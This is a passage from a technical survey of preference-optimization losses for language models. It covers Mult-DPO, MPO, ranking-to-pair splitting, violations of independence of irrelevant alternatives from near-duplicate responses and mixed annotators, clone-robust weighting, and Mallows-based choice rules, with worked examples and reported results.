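where W is the combined weight of all the responses and the product divides each good weight by it. For A and B this is 2 × 4/7 × 2/7, or 0.33. The figure is below 0.61 because the draws can also produce A twice, or B twice, which no annotator could record. Zhu, Steck and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is never smaller than the exact one, and that the gap is at most (k − 1) · log(1 + w_good/w_bad), where w_good is the combined weight of the good responses. In the example the gap is 0.62 and the limit is 1.95. With seven bad responses as weak as C instead of one, the gap shrinks to 0.27. They conclude that more bad responses, or better ones, make the approximation tighter.

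Multi-Preference Optimization (MPO), by Gupta and colleagues, instead uses the probability that a single pick from the whole set is a good response. This is the combined weight of the good responses divided by the combined weight of all responses. For A and B, it is 6/7.

All of these losses reduce to DPO for one good response and one bad one. On the record "A and B good, C bad" they behave quite differently, as does the DPO loss summed over every pair of a good and a bad response:

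| Loss | Probability given to the record | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Plackett–Luce | 0.61 | +0.13 | +0.30 | −0.43 |
| Mult-DPO | 0.33 | −0.14 | +0.43 | −0.29 |
| MPO | 0.86 | +0.10 | +0.05 | −0.14 |
| All good–bad pairs | 0.53 | +0.20 | +0.33 | −0.53 |

Mult-DPO pushes A down even though the annotator called it good. Its push on a good response y is 1 − k · P(y|S), where k is the number of good responses and P(y|S) is the predicted share of single picks that go to y. The push turns negative when that share exceeds 1/k, so the loss moves the good responses toward equal scores. MPO instead gives the stronger good response the larger push. Its loss can become very small while B still scores below C, as long as A scores far above both.

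Neither loss recovers the true weights from annotators who follow the Plackett–Luce model. Suppose each annotator marks her top two of the three as good. With unlimited records, the Mult-DPO loss is lowest when each response's predicted share equals its share of the marks, which gives weights in the ratio 94 : 75 : 41 instead of the true 4 : 2 : 1. The order is right, but the odds of A against C fall from 4 to 2.3. The MPO loss is lowest when C has no weight at all and A and B are in the ratio 30 : 11, although 41 of every 105 annotators marked C as good. A record with A and C as the good pair adds little to the MPO loss as long as A has most of the weight, so these records do little to keep C's weight above zero.

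Gupta and colleagues prove a related result, that their loss reaches a stationary point only as the probability of every rejected response goes to zero, and present it as an advantage because it separates the groups clearly. For a policy that should also predict choices it is a drawback. (Another of their theorems states that bias falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of good responses per prompt. Its proof takes for granted that the trained model reproduces the average of the good responses it saw, so it is a statement about sample averages that would hold for any loss with that property.)

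### How the group losses performed

Zhu, Steck and colleagues tested Mult-DPO on books, films and requests for recommendations on Reddit, ranking the entire catalogue for each test case. For films, they treated five-star ratings as good and random unrated films as bad. With a model of 3 billion parameters, NDCG@5 was as follows:

| Loss | Goodreads | MovieLens | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair (DPO) | 0.087 | 0.056 | 0.092 |
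| One winner (S-DPO) | 0.118 | 0.063 | 0.104 |
| All good–bad pairs | 0.125 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| Mult-DPO | 0.129 | 0.075 | 0.137 |

The scores have standard errors between 0.002 and 0.0035, so the lead over all good–bad pairs is clear on Reddit, where each request has the most good answers, but could be chance on Goodreads. Preference training was not always necessary. On films, BigRec, which only fine-tunes the model on examples of good recommendations, scored 0.0747 against 0.0751 for Mult-DPO, and it scored slightly higher than Mult-DPO with the smaller model.

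On a subset with at most three good items per case, the researchers also computed the exact loss during training, and it stayed below the Mult-DPO loss, as the theorem implies. Drawing harder bad items from the current policy at the start of each epoch improved the results on Goodreads. For star ratings, they extended the method to several ordered groups by applying the two-group loss at each boundary and treating all the lower groups as the bad responses. Dividing films into four levels raised the small model's NDCG@5 from 0.065 to 0.073.

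The most controlled comparison of MPO with DPO uses existing responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. Mistral 7B's length-corrected win rate rose from 16.6% with DPO to 18.4% with MPO, and Llama 3 8B's from 16.9% to 18.4%. On Arena-Hard, another test of chat models, the differences were half a point or less. The main reported gain comes from a second experiment, in which instruction-tuned models wrote five responses to each prompt, a reward model scored them, and MPO was applied to the top two and the bottom two. Llama 3 8B won 49.0% of comparisons with MPO, against 40.3% with DPO. However, Gupta and colleagues took the DPO figure from the paper on another method, SimPO, so differences in the training set-up could account for part of the gap.

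They also found that performance improved as the number of responses per prompt grew from two to eight, and that MPO outperformed DPO with the same training time, even though each MPO step takes longer.

A weighted version of MPO gives more influence to responses whose scores are far from the average for their prompt, and it raised the two win rates on UltraFeedback to 20.3% and 20.1%. The paper gives two conflicting definitions of the weight. In the main text, a very bad response gets extra weight, so training pushes it down harder, but in the appendix formula it gets less weight than a mildly bad one. It is unclear which version produced the results.

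### Cutting rankings into pairs

Many developers avoid these losses and split each ranking into pairs, which any DPO program can read. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao compare splitting with using the full Plackett–Luce likelihood, for rewards that are linear in d known features. With either method, the error shrinks in proportion to the square root of d/n, where n is the number of rankings. The full likelihood is more efficient (its estimates vary less in large samples), and the researchers confirmed this in simulations.

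How much efficiency the cutting costs depends on the size of the set. For equally good responses the large-sample variances have simple formulas, and the table compares the number of annotated sets that each record needs to estimate the rewards equally well:

| What the developer uses | Sets of 3 | Sets of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Full ranking, full likelihood | 1 | 1 |
| Full ranking, cut into all pairs | 1.04 | 1.14 |
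| Order of the top three | 1 | 2.4 |
| The winner only | 1.75 | 6.9 |
| One pair chosen at random | 2.3 | 12.3 |

Splitting a ranking into all its pairs loses at most a quarter of the efficiency, however large the set. Discarding most of the order loses far more. This comparison is per annotated set, though, and an annotator can pick the best of nine responses much faster than rank all nine. A developer who treats the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine as independent overestimates how much data there is, and the estimated variance of the rewards comes out at less than a third of its true value.

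An accurately fitted reward does not guarantee a good policy. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao measure the error only for differences in reward that the comparisons cover. They construct cases in which a policy that always picks the response with the highest fitted reward stays well short of the best policy, however much data there is, because the fitted reward can be too high for responses that annotators rarely compared. A pessimistic version, which lowers the reward of such responses, avoids the problem.

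### Keeping only some of the pairs

A developer who keeps only some of the pairs from each ranking has to be careful about which. The Plackett–Luce table for A, B and C gives the odds that each way of cutting produces:

| Pairs kept from each ranking | A to B | B to C | A to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| First with each of the others | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Second with third | 2 | 2 | 4 |
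| First with second | 1.7 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Neighbours (first with second, second with third) | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| First with last | 3.3 | 2.4 | 8 |

The first three cuts preserve the true odds because each pick in the Plackett–Luce model is a softmax choice from the responses that remain. Pairing the picked response with every remaining one, or with one drawn at random, preserves the ratio of the paired responses' weights. The other cuts distort that ratio because they use the annotator's later picks to decide which loser to keep. Pairing the first response with the second selects closely matched pairs and narrows the gaps between responses, while pairing it with the last selects one-sided pairs and widens the gaps.

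Gupta and colleagues report that standard implementations of DPO nevertheless pair the first response with the last. As in the previous section, the recorded odds of A against C are then 8 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, so the fitted difference in reward grows from 1.39 to 2.08. With β = 0.5, the policy that fits these records raises the probability of A relative to C by a factor of 64 instead of 16, as if the developer had set β to one third for this pair.

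The distortion grows with the size of the set. In the earlier set of nine, where A has four times the weight of each of its eight rivals, A comes first in one ranking in three and last in one in 495. If each pair matches the first response with the last, A therefore wins its pairs by 165 to 1 instead of 4 to 1.

Pairing the first-ranked response with the last gives cleaner labels. In the three-response example, the better response wins 80% of these pairs, against 71% of all pairs. If the developer only wants to learn which responses are better, that may justify exaggerating the difference between them. If the developer wants to learn how much better they are, and uses only one pair per prompt, pairing the winner with a random loser is safer.

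These calculations assume that annotators' rankings vary as the Plackett–Luce model predicts. In practice a reward model often picks the pairs, as in the second MPO experiment. A fixed reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so A either always beats C or never does. Because no record contradicts that order, the fitted difference in reward for that pair has no finite best value, whichever pairs the developer keeps. The reward model's errors can average out only across prompts, and only if they differ between prompts. A reward model that overrates long answers does so on every prompt, and choosing the highest and lowest scores from a large set selects the responses on which such errors are largest.

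## Near-duplicate responses and annotators who disagree

The losses in the previous section recover the right odds only if annotators' choices satisfy IIA, meaning that the ratio of two responses' probabilities of being chosen stays the same whatever other responses are shown. This is unlikely when the responses are sampled from one language model, because many of them give the same answer in different words.

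Xu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that guesses someone's favourite pet. Half the population prefers dogs and half prefers cats. When the options are "dog" and "cat", the softmax rule reproduces this split by giving both words the same weight. If "feline" is added with the same weight as "cat", the rule gives each word a probability of one third. But dog lovers have no reason to switch to "feline", so one would expect half the people to go on choosing "dog" and a quarter to choose each of the two synonyms.

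### How the minority's response wins

When the groups are uneven, the same mistake can reverse the order of the responses. Suppose 60% of annotators want a short answer and 40% want a long one. They choose between a short response A, a rewording of it called A′, and a long response B. The annotators who want a short answer have no preference between A and A′, so they pick one at random. A and A′ each get 30% of the picks, and B gets 40%.

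DPO with the one-winner loss can match these frequencies exactly, with choice weights in the ratio 3 : 3 : 4. B's implicit reward is then higher than A's by ln(4/3), or 0.29, although most annotators prefer A. If the same people had compared only A with B, the odds would have been 3 to 2 in favour of A, and A's implicit reward would have been higher by ln(3/2), or 0.41.

Xu and colleagues mention a possible remedy, which is to convert each pick from a larger set into several pairwise choices, though they warn that it may have flaws of its own. In this example it achieves nothing. A pick of A becomes "A over A′" and "A over B", and a pick of B becomes "B over A" and "B over A′", so A beats B in 30 records for every 40 in which it loses. Full rankings do better, because an annotator who wants a short answer puts both A and A′ above B:

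| What the developer trains on | Fitted odds of A against B |
|---|---|
| Comparisons of two responses | 3 to 2 |
| Best of three | 3 to 4 |
| Best of three, split into pairs | 3 to 4 |
| Full ranking, Plackett–Luce loss | 2 to 1 |
| Full ranking, split into pairs | 3 to 2 |

Earlier, the full Plackett–Luce likelihood made better use of a ranking than pairs did. That finding holds when annotators follow the Plackett–Luce model. The annotators here do not, and in the last two rows the full likelihood exaggerates the majority's preference, while the pairs estimate it correctly.

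### How large a majority has to be

Xu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In their model, every response belongs to one of two kinds, and every annotator likes one kind and is indifferent among the responses within it. Let p be the share of annotators who like the first kind, and let ζ be the share of the reference policy's responses that are of that kind. The developer draws K responses at random from the reference policy for each choice set. For K of three or more, DPO then converges to a policy that produces only the second kind whenever p is less than

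F(ζ) = (ζ − ζ^K) / (1 − ζ^K − (1 − ζ)^K)

F is the average share of first-kind responses in the sets that contain both kinds, since sets with only one kind can't be used to tell which kind people prefer. If the two kinds had equal rewards, the softmax rule would predict that the first kind wins with probability equal to its share of the responses in the set. A kind that makes up two thirds of the responses but wins 60% of the time has won less often than predicted, so the fit gives it a lower reward than the other kind.

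In the paper's simulation, 60% of annotators like the first kind of response, and the reference policy produces it 80% of the time. For sets of three, the threshold is (0.8 − 0.512)/(1 − 0.512 − 0.008), which exactly equals the majority's share of 0.60, so the theorem does not apply. For sets of four, the threshold is 0.66, which is above the majority's share. Averaging over a hundred runs, Xu and colleagues found that with enough data the policy learned to produce the popular kind when trained on pairs and the unpopular kind when trained on larger sets.

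The table gives the threshold for other cases:

| Responses in the set | ζ = 0.6 | ζ = 0.8 | ζ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

The threshold rises with ζ, so the failure is more likely when the reference policy already produces what most people like. The threshold also rises with the number of responses in the set. With nine responses and a reference policy that produces what most people like 90% of the time, even a four-fifths majority would lose. Splitting the picks into pairs doesn't change any of these thresholds.

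An ordinary DPO policy would move less than the theorem implies. Xu and colleagues multiply the reward in the objective by the number of records, so the KL penalty matters less as the data grow, and in the limit the policy produces only one kind of response. With β fixed, the fit to the simulation's sets of four gives the unpopular kind a reward advantage of about 0.30. That raises its share of the policy's output from 20% to 31% if β is 0.5, and to 83% if β is 0.1. Training on pairs with β at 0.1 would instead have reduced its share to less than 1%.

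Near-duplicates can also distort pairwise training if a method uses the policy's own log-probability as the reward, without dividing by the reference policy. Xu and colleagues show this for two such methods, inclusive learning and sequence likelihood calibration. Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of response, which has 10 possible wordings, and 40% prefer another, which has 100. To match the pairwise choices, inclusive learning makes each wording of the first kind 1.5 times as probable as each wording of the second. Because the second kind has more wordings, the model produces the first kind only 15/115, or 13%, of the time. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, since there are more ways to word a long answer than a short one. Pairwise DPO avoids the problem because it fits the ratio of the policy to the reference policy, and the number of wordings affects both alike.

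### The Oppenheimer experiment

To see whether a real reward model would make the same mistake, Xu and colleagues ran an experiment with the single prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to answer in one short sentence, and GPT-4 added some background. They sampled 200 responses from each model, set half aside for testing, and built two training sets of 800 queries. Each query had one response from each model in the first set, and one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4 in the second.

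GPT-4 also played the annotators. For 70% of the choices its instructions were to pick as someone who wanted to learn more about the question, and for the other 30%, as someone who wanted a concise answer. It chose a GPT-4 response about 70% of the time in both training sets. Under IIA, a 70% share in pairs would have grown to 87.5% against three GPT-4 responses, so these choices clearly violate it. (The paper's own illustration of this point contains a slip. It states that if an annotator picks the concise response over one informative response with probability 2/5, IIA would raise that to 2/3 when there are three informative responses. IIA would lower it to 2/11.)

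The researchers then fine-tuned a small version of Google's PaLM 2 as a reward model and tested it on 1,000 new pairs. After training on pairs, it picked the annotator's choice about 70% of the time and almost always scored the GPT-4 response higher. After training on sets of four, it picked the annotator's choice less than 50% of the time, worse than guessing, and tended to score the GPT-3.5 response higher.

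The result follows from how the researchers built the sets. With three GPT-4 responses out of four, GPT-4 needs more than 75% of the picks to come out ahead, and it got about 70%. With two responses from each model, the softmax fit would have put GPT-4 first. The annotators' division into two camps also came from the instructions the researchers gave them. The researchers say that other prompts gave similar results but report only this one. They trained a separate reward model instead of a DPO policy, though they prove that the two have the same optimum. The models date from 2023, but this matters little because the reversal depends on the proportions in the set. The experiment does not show how often real choice sets are this lopsided or how often real annotators are this indifferent between similar responses.

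### Coherent choices that no single reward describes

The annotators who chose among A, A′ and B are coherent. Suppose 30% of them rank the responses A, A′, B, another 30% rank them A′, A, B, and the remaining 40% put B first and the other two in random order. This distribution of rankings produces both the 3 to 2 preference for A over B in pairs and the 3 to 4 result in the set of three, a combination the softmax rule can't produce.

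Any population with mixed tastes can behave this way, even without near-duplicates. A mixture of ranking distributions is also a ranking distribution, so a population is coherent whenever its members are, but a mixture of softmax rules is generally not a softmax rule. Suppose half the annotators have the running example's weights of 4 : 2 : 1 for A, B and C, and the other half have weights of 1 : 2 : 4. Each annotator satisfies IIA. Across the population, every pair is tied because the two halves' preferences cancel out. When the annotators choose from all three responses, A and C each get 5/14 of the picks (0.36) and B gets 4/14 (0.29).

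DPO trained on pairs from this population gives all three responses the same reward and leaves the policy unchanged. DPO trained on picks from three learns weights of 5 : 4 : 5, so it predicts that A beats B five times in nine, even though the two are tied in the pairs. No single implicit reward describes both kinds of data, although each kind has one that describes it exactly.

A tied pair is also ambiguous because people may hold opposite preferences, or they may have no preference and have chosen only because the form made them. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) investigates when pairwise data can separate lasting differences between people from indifference hidden by a forced choice.

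Developers who must train one policy for everybody have to decide which reward it should optimise. Shirali and colleagues argue for the average of the different groups' rewards, and find that learning it takes additional information about the annotators. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that any method using only pairwise comparisons can miss the average reward by an arbitrarily large amount, even with two annotators, two responses and unlimited comparisons.

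Suppose A wins 60% of its comparisons with B, and two annotators each supply half of them. If both prefer A 60% of the time, the average difference in reward is 0.41. If instead one prefers A 99.99% of the time and the other 20.01%, the average is 3.9. The records look the same, and DPO fits 0.41 in both cases. The first annotator's preference is far stronger in the second case, but she can't choose A more than 100% of the time, so the data don't reflect most of that strength. *The Sign Estimator* describes the same distortion, in which the standard fit gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little, and proposes another way to combine the choices.

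### What a choice from three reveals about a mixed population

Pairwise choices don't reveal opposite tastes, because the tastes cancel exactly. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use this to prove that one pairwise choice per annotator can't reveal the distribution of tastes, however many annotators there are. In their model, each response has known features, such as relevance and style, and each annotator gives each feature a weight. The reward is the weighted sum. If half the population has one set of weights and the other half has the same weights with the signs reversed, the population splits evenly on every pair, whether the preferences are weak or strong.

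Choices from three responses do reveal how strongly the camps differ. Take the two halves from the previous example and multiply all their rewards by the same factor:

| Factor | Each pair | Share of picks for B from three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (everyone indifferent) | tied | 0.33 |
| 1 | tied | 0.29 |
| 2 | tied | 0.19 |
| Very large | tied | 0 |

B is the compromise that nobody dislikes and nobody puts first, and its share falls as the camps move apart.

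Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics by Fox and colleagues to show that one choice from three responses per annotator is enough to determine the whole distribution of weights, given infinitely many annotators. The conditions are demanding, because the rewards must be linear in the known features, the features must vary freely across the choice sets, and the developer must assign prompts and responses without regard to the annotators' tastes. Chidambaram and colleagues explain that this result is consistent with the earlier finding that even complete choice data for four responses can leave the rankings uncertain, because that finding concerns a fixed set of responses. The theorem compares choices across many sets with different features and relies on the linear formula to connect them.

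A developer could also ask each annotator more questions. If an annotator judges enough varied pairs, at least as many as there are features, the developer can work out her weights from her own choice probabilities. Chidambaram and colleagues consider this impractical for realistic reward models, which have many features. But a developer who only wants to detect that the population is mixed needs far fewer answers. In the example with opposite halves, people who choose A over B also choose B over C five times in nine, compared with one time in two if everyone were indifferent. Two answers per person would reveal the difference, provided the developer records who gave them.

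Chidambaram and colleagues propose EM-DPO, which learns a separate policy for each type of annotator without knowing who belongs to which type. It starts with several copies of the reference policy. For each annotator, it computes how probable her recorded choices are under each policy and uses this to calculate the probability that she belongs to each type. It then trains each policy on all the records, weighting each record by the probability that its annotator belongs to that policy's type, and repeats both steps. The method uses the one-winner loss, so each choice set can contain two or more responses.

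They tested it on simulated annotators who each made one choice between phrases describing personalities. Two groups, each with 30% of the annotators, had exactly opposite tastes, and the remaining 40% formed a third group. The table gives each group's accuracy under the learned policy that suited it best.

| Method | First group | Opposite group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO policy for everyone | 0.532 | 0.512 | 0.666 |
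| EM-DPO, choices from two | 0.515 | 0.550 | 0.651 |
| EM-DPO, choices from three | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.634 |
| Separate DPO policies, groups known | 0.760 | 0.773 | 0.710 |

The first row shows that the single policy from ordinary DPO mostly learns the tastes of the third group, because the two opposed groups make up 60% of the population but their choices offset each other. Choices from three raised accuracy for the opposed groups by 3 to 7 points over choices from two, and lowered it slightly for the third group. This gives the theory some support, but all the accuracies remain far below what DPO achieved when the groups were known. A pick from three also carries more information than a pick from two, so part of the gain might have come from collecting more pairs.

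In a second test, 1,500 simulated annotators from four countries each answered 32 opinion questions, choosing between two options. EM-DPO predicted choices better than a single DPO policy for Britain and Pakistan, and worse for Indonesia and Mexico. Combining the learned policies into one that protects the worst-served group had a clearer benefit. Compared with having its own policy, no group lost more than 1.73 in reward under the combined policy, while the largest loss under ordinary DPO was 3.18.

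### Weighting near-duplicates

Near-duplicate responses can affect the fitted rewards more than slightly even when developers train on pairs, a setting in which Xu and colleagues regard the problem as mild. Procaccia and colleagues call a method robust to approximate clones if adding a near-duplicate of an existing response barely changes the fitted rewards. They prove that the usual Bradley–Terry fit, with a small penalty on large rewards, is not robust in this sense.

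If every pair of responses is compared equally often, the fit ranks the responses by their average win rate against all the others. This is much like the Borda count, a voting rule that candidates can manipulate by entering copies of themselves or their rivals. Adding a second copy of a response raises the average win rate of responses that do well against it.

Take twenty annotators, of whom seven rank the responses ABC, five ACB and eight BCA. Twelve of the twenty prefer A to B and twelve prefer A to C, while fifteen prefer B to C. Then add C′, a rewording of C that everyone considers equally good:

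| Response | Average win rate without C′ | Average win rate with C′ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.33 | 0.38 |

The fitted probability that A beats B falls from about 0.52 to 0.47, so B overtakes A even though 60% of the annotators still prefer A. This can happen only because these preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model. In the running example, where the preferences do fit, adding copies of C would leave the fitted odds between A and B unchanged.

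Procaccia and colleagues propose giving near-duplicates less weight in the loss. They represent each response as a point in space, using a language model's numerical embedding of the text, and weight it by the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response. They then multiply the loss for each pair by the weights of both responses. For three responses at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) of a unit square, the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last one at (0.9, 1) changes the first two weights only to 0.34 and 0.24, and the copy and the original share the rest. In the example with twenty annotators, giving C and C′ each half of C's former weight would restore the original fit and return A to first place.

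Procaccia and colleagues proved that the weighted fit is robust to approximate clones, and tested the fit on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o mini. The same model simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the ordinary fit, adding near-duplicates moved the highest average reward from descriptions focused on romance to those focused on art. With the weighted fit, the rewards hardly changed. The researchers present this as a single case chosen to show the problem, and draw no conclusion about how common it is.

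The same weights could also correct the fit when annotators pick one response from several. If A and A′ each count for half in the softmax rule, picks of 30% for A, 30% for A′ and 40% for B give the correct odds of 3 to 2 in favour of A over B. But the theorem does not cover this case, and a developer would have to know which responses are duplicates. The proof assumes that annotators' rewards change little between responses whose embeddings are close. A single "not" can turn a right answer into a wrong one while barely changing the embedding, and weighting would then treat opposite answers as copies. The theorem also assumes many comparisons of every pair, whereas developers often generate new responses for each comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses first and comparing the groups.

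### Context effects in people and language models

Mixed tastes and near-duplicates violate IIA but not coherence. Psychologists have also reported choices that violate both. The best-known case is the attraction effect (or decoy effect). *Instructed to Bias* (2023), which tests language models for human-like biases, uses a design that Huber and colleagues introduced in 1982. People choose between two comparable products, and then a third is added that is clearly worse than one of them but not clearly worse than the other. Almost nobody chooses the third product, but more people choose the one that is clearly better than it. No ranking distribution can produce this result, because under any such distribution, adding an option never raises the probability of choosing another.

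*Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports the attraction effect in language models that choose between job candidates. It also notes that some researchers, including Frederick and colleagues, failed to replicate the effect in people, so human annotators may not show it when they compare written responses.

The most detailed measurements come from Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* They tested Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. The tasks included sorting bank customers' messages by topic. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and made almost 300,000 calls to Jev. In the main tests, they first offered it the right label and the strongest wrong one, then added a third option.

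When the third option was a paraphrase of the wrong label, the right label's average probability hardly moved, from 0.656 to 0.640. The softmax rule predicts a fall to about 0.49. The small change matches what Xu and colleagues expected from cat lovers and dog lovers. But the paraphrase was an imperfect substitute for the original wording, because it took only about a third of their combined probability instead of half.

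Adding a different label that resembled the wrong one also took probability from it, and moved the log-odds towards the right label by 0.10. An attraction effect would have moved them towards the wrong label. Rajput and colleagues found that similar options compete with each other, as near-duplicates do.

Some of Jev's choices are nevertheless incoherent. In the main tests, adding an unrelated news topic typically changed the log-odds between the other two options by 0.20 to 0.23, after allowing for random variation between calls, even though the topic received at most 0.1% of the probability. If the two options were evenly matched, one of them would gain about five percentage points, which no ranking distribution permits. When the extra options were unrelated to the task, the change grew from 0.26 with four options to 1.02 with 255. Annotators usually see fewer than ten responses, so the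 figure for four options is more relevant to them.

The researchers also ran two open models on the contested cases. One, Kev-4B, scores each option separately and then rescales the scores. Adding a third option barely changed its odds between the first two, and a paraphrase of the wrong label lowered the probability of the right one, roughly as the softmax rule predicts. A policy trained by DPO works the same way, because it computes the implicit reward of each response independently of the others. It cannot learn to treat a response differently when a near-duplicate is present, however much data it gets.

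The other model, a version of Qwen, read all the options in one prompt, and adding an option changed its log-odds by 0.70 to 1.10. If a developer uses a general language model as the annotator and shows it every response at once, its choices may depend this heavily on which responses are in the set.

Asking about each option separately avoids the dependence but makes the choice less accurate. When Rajput and colleagues asked Jev a yes-or-no question about each option, adding options changed the log ratio between the first two by less than 0.02. But the option with the highest probability of "yes" was right 8.7 percentage points less often than the option Jev picked from the full list.

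## Choice rules other than the softmax rule

The softmax rule cannot reproduce the IIA violations described in the previous section, however much data a developer collects. A developer could keep the implicit reward but change the choice rule. Tang and Feng turn this idea into a general method, Ranked Choice Preference Optimization. It puts the implicit reward into any choice rule that meets two conditions, then trains the policy to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. DPO is the special case that uses the Bradley–Terry model.

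### What a rule must satisfy

The first condition, reward sufficiency, is the assumption from the opening section that the prompt and the choice set affect the annotator's pick only through the rewards. The second is that a developer can estimate the rewards from the records. This requires the records to determine the rewards, apart from harmless changes such as adding a constant to all of them, and the likelihood to be simple enough to give gradients for training.

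The implicit reward leaves out β log Z(x), which is the same for every response to the prompt x. A choice rule for DPO therefore has to depend only on quantities that stay the same when a constant is added to every reward, such as the differences between rewards or their order.

Several rules from earlier sections are alternatives to the softmax rule, including those with reversed Gumbel noise and with normal noise, though normal noise requires numerical integration. Tang and Feng also list the nested logit model, in which similar responses share part of their noise. It would suit near-duplicates, but someone has to specify which responses are similar, because the rewards do not contain that information. A rule that depends only on rewards must treat a rewording of response A the same as a new, equally good answer.

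### A rule that uses only the order of the rewards

The main alternative that Tang and Feng develop is a Mallows model, which gives a ranking of the responses less probability the further it is from a central ranking. Here the central ranking sorts the responses by reward. The dispersion φ, a number between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the probability falls.

Most ways of measuring the distance between rankings lead to complicated formulas for choices from a set. Tang and Feng use one called the reverse major index, which does not. If d(y, S) is the number of responses in S with a higher reward than y, then

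P(y | S; x) = φ^d(y, S) / (1 + φ + … + φ^(|S| − 1))

When φ is near 0, annotators almost always pick the best response. When it is near 1, they pick almost at random.

With φ = 1/2, the relative chances of A, B and C are 1, 1/2 and 1/4, so annotators choosing from all three pick them with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The softmax rule predicts the same probabilities in the running example. When annotators choose between two responses, however, they pick the better one with probability 2/3, whichever two they are given. They therefore pick A over C with probability 2/3, whereas the softmax rule predicts 4/5.

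This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), because the odds of A against C are 4 to 1 when B is in the set and 2 to 1 when it is not. Only direct comparisons of A with C can distinguish the two rules, since both give the same probabilities for picks from all three responses and for comparisons of A with B or of B with C.

No Bradley–Terry reward fits these pairwise preferences, as an earlier section showed, but the Mallows model fits all three exactly.

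It is also coherent, because a single ranking distribution produces all these choices. The reverse major index looks only at neighbours in a ranking. With three responses, it adds 2 to the distance if the first two are in the wrong order and 1 if the last two are, and each ranking has a probability proportional to φ raised to its distance:

| Ranking | Distance | Mallows model, φ = 1/2 | Plackett–Luce model |
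|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| ACB | 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| BAC | 2 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| BCA | 1 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| CAB | 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| CBA | 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The Mallows probabilities are 8/21, 4/21, 2/21, 4/21, 2/21 and 1/21. A comes first with probability 12/21, or 4/7. The probability that A ranks above B is 14/21, or 2/3, and it is the same for B above C and for A above C.

The two models disagree only about annotators who put B first. Under Plackett–Luce, these annotators prefer A to C by 4 to 1. Under this Mallows model, they prefer C to A by 2 to 1, although A is the better response. BCA has two pairs in the wrong order and BAC only one, yet BCA is twice as probable. The model's formula for choices is convenient, but its distribution of complete rankings is odd, and it is hard to think of annotators who would behave this way. The standard Mallows model, which measures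 distance by counting the pairs in the wrong order, makes BAC twice as probable as BCA. It gives the same probabilities for the first choice from the three, but A beats C with probability 16/21, or 0.76.

Because only the order of the responses matters, a slightly better response is chosen as often as a much better one. Tang and Feng regard this as a form of robustness, since errors in the size of a reward don't affect the choice if they leave the order unchanged. When φ = 1/2, the best response is also chosen at least half the time, however many others are added, whereas under the softmax rule adding enough weak responses can reduce its share to almost nothing.

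### What smoothing does to the probabilities

The exact Mallows loss for a recorded winner is the number of responses in the set with a higher implicit reward than the winner, multiplied by −log φ. This number changes only in jumps, so the gradient of the loss is zero almost everywhere. β has no effect on the loss, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged. Any policy with the right order has the lowest possible loss, whether it has raised A's probability relative to B's by 1% or by a factor of four, so the exact loss does not determine how far the policy should move.

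To get a usable gradient, Tang and Feng replace each yes-or-no comparison with a sigmoid. If the annotator picks y* from S, the loss becomes

L = −log φ · Σ_{z ∈ S∖{y*}} σ( r(z) − r(y*) )

where r is the implicit reward. The formula leaves out the denominator of the choice probability, which in the exact model is a constant that training can ignore. After smoothing, that is no longer true. If one turns the smoothed loss back into probabilities using the old denominator, they do not add up to one. With the implicit rewards of the running example and φ = 1/2, they are:

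| Choice set | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.53 | 0.42 | | 0.95 |
| A and C | 0.58 | | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| A, B and C | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.89 |

The totals approach one only when the gaps between rewards become very large. Dividing by the actual total would restore a proper choice rule, but it would also add a policy-dependent term to the loss.

Leaving that term out changes what the policy learns. Suppose annotators choose A over B two times in three, and let q = σ(r(A) − r(B)). The average smoothed loss on this pair is −log φ · [2/3 · (1 − q) + 1/3 · q], which falls linearly as q rises. Training therefore widens the gap between A and B without limit, and would do the same if they chose A only 51% of the time. In contrast, the DPO loss is lowest at q = 2/3, the true probability. A developer can use rewards trained with the smoothed Mallows loss to rank responses,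 but not to estimate how many annotators will agree with the ranking.

In return, the smoothed Mallows loss is less sensitive to wrong labels than DPO, which responds strongly when a record contradicts what the policy has learned. The push on the recorded winner's log-probability is β(1 − q) under DPO and −log φ · β · q(1 − q) under the smoothed Mallows loss, where q is now the predicted probability of that winner. In the running example, a record of C beating A gets a push of 0.8β from DPO, four times the push from a record of A beating C. The smoothed Mallows loss gives both records the same push. This limits the damage if the surprising record is a mistake, but it also favours the majority when the disagreement is real. When A wins four times in five, DPO's pushes cancel, but the Mallows loss leaves a net push in A's favour.

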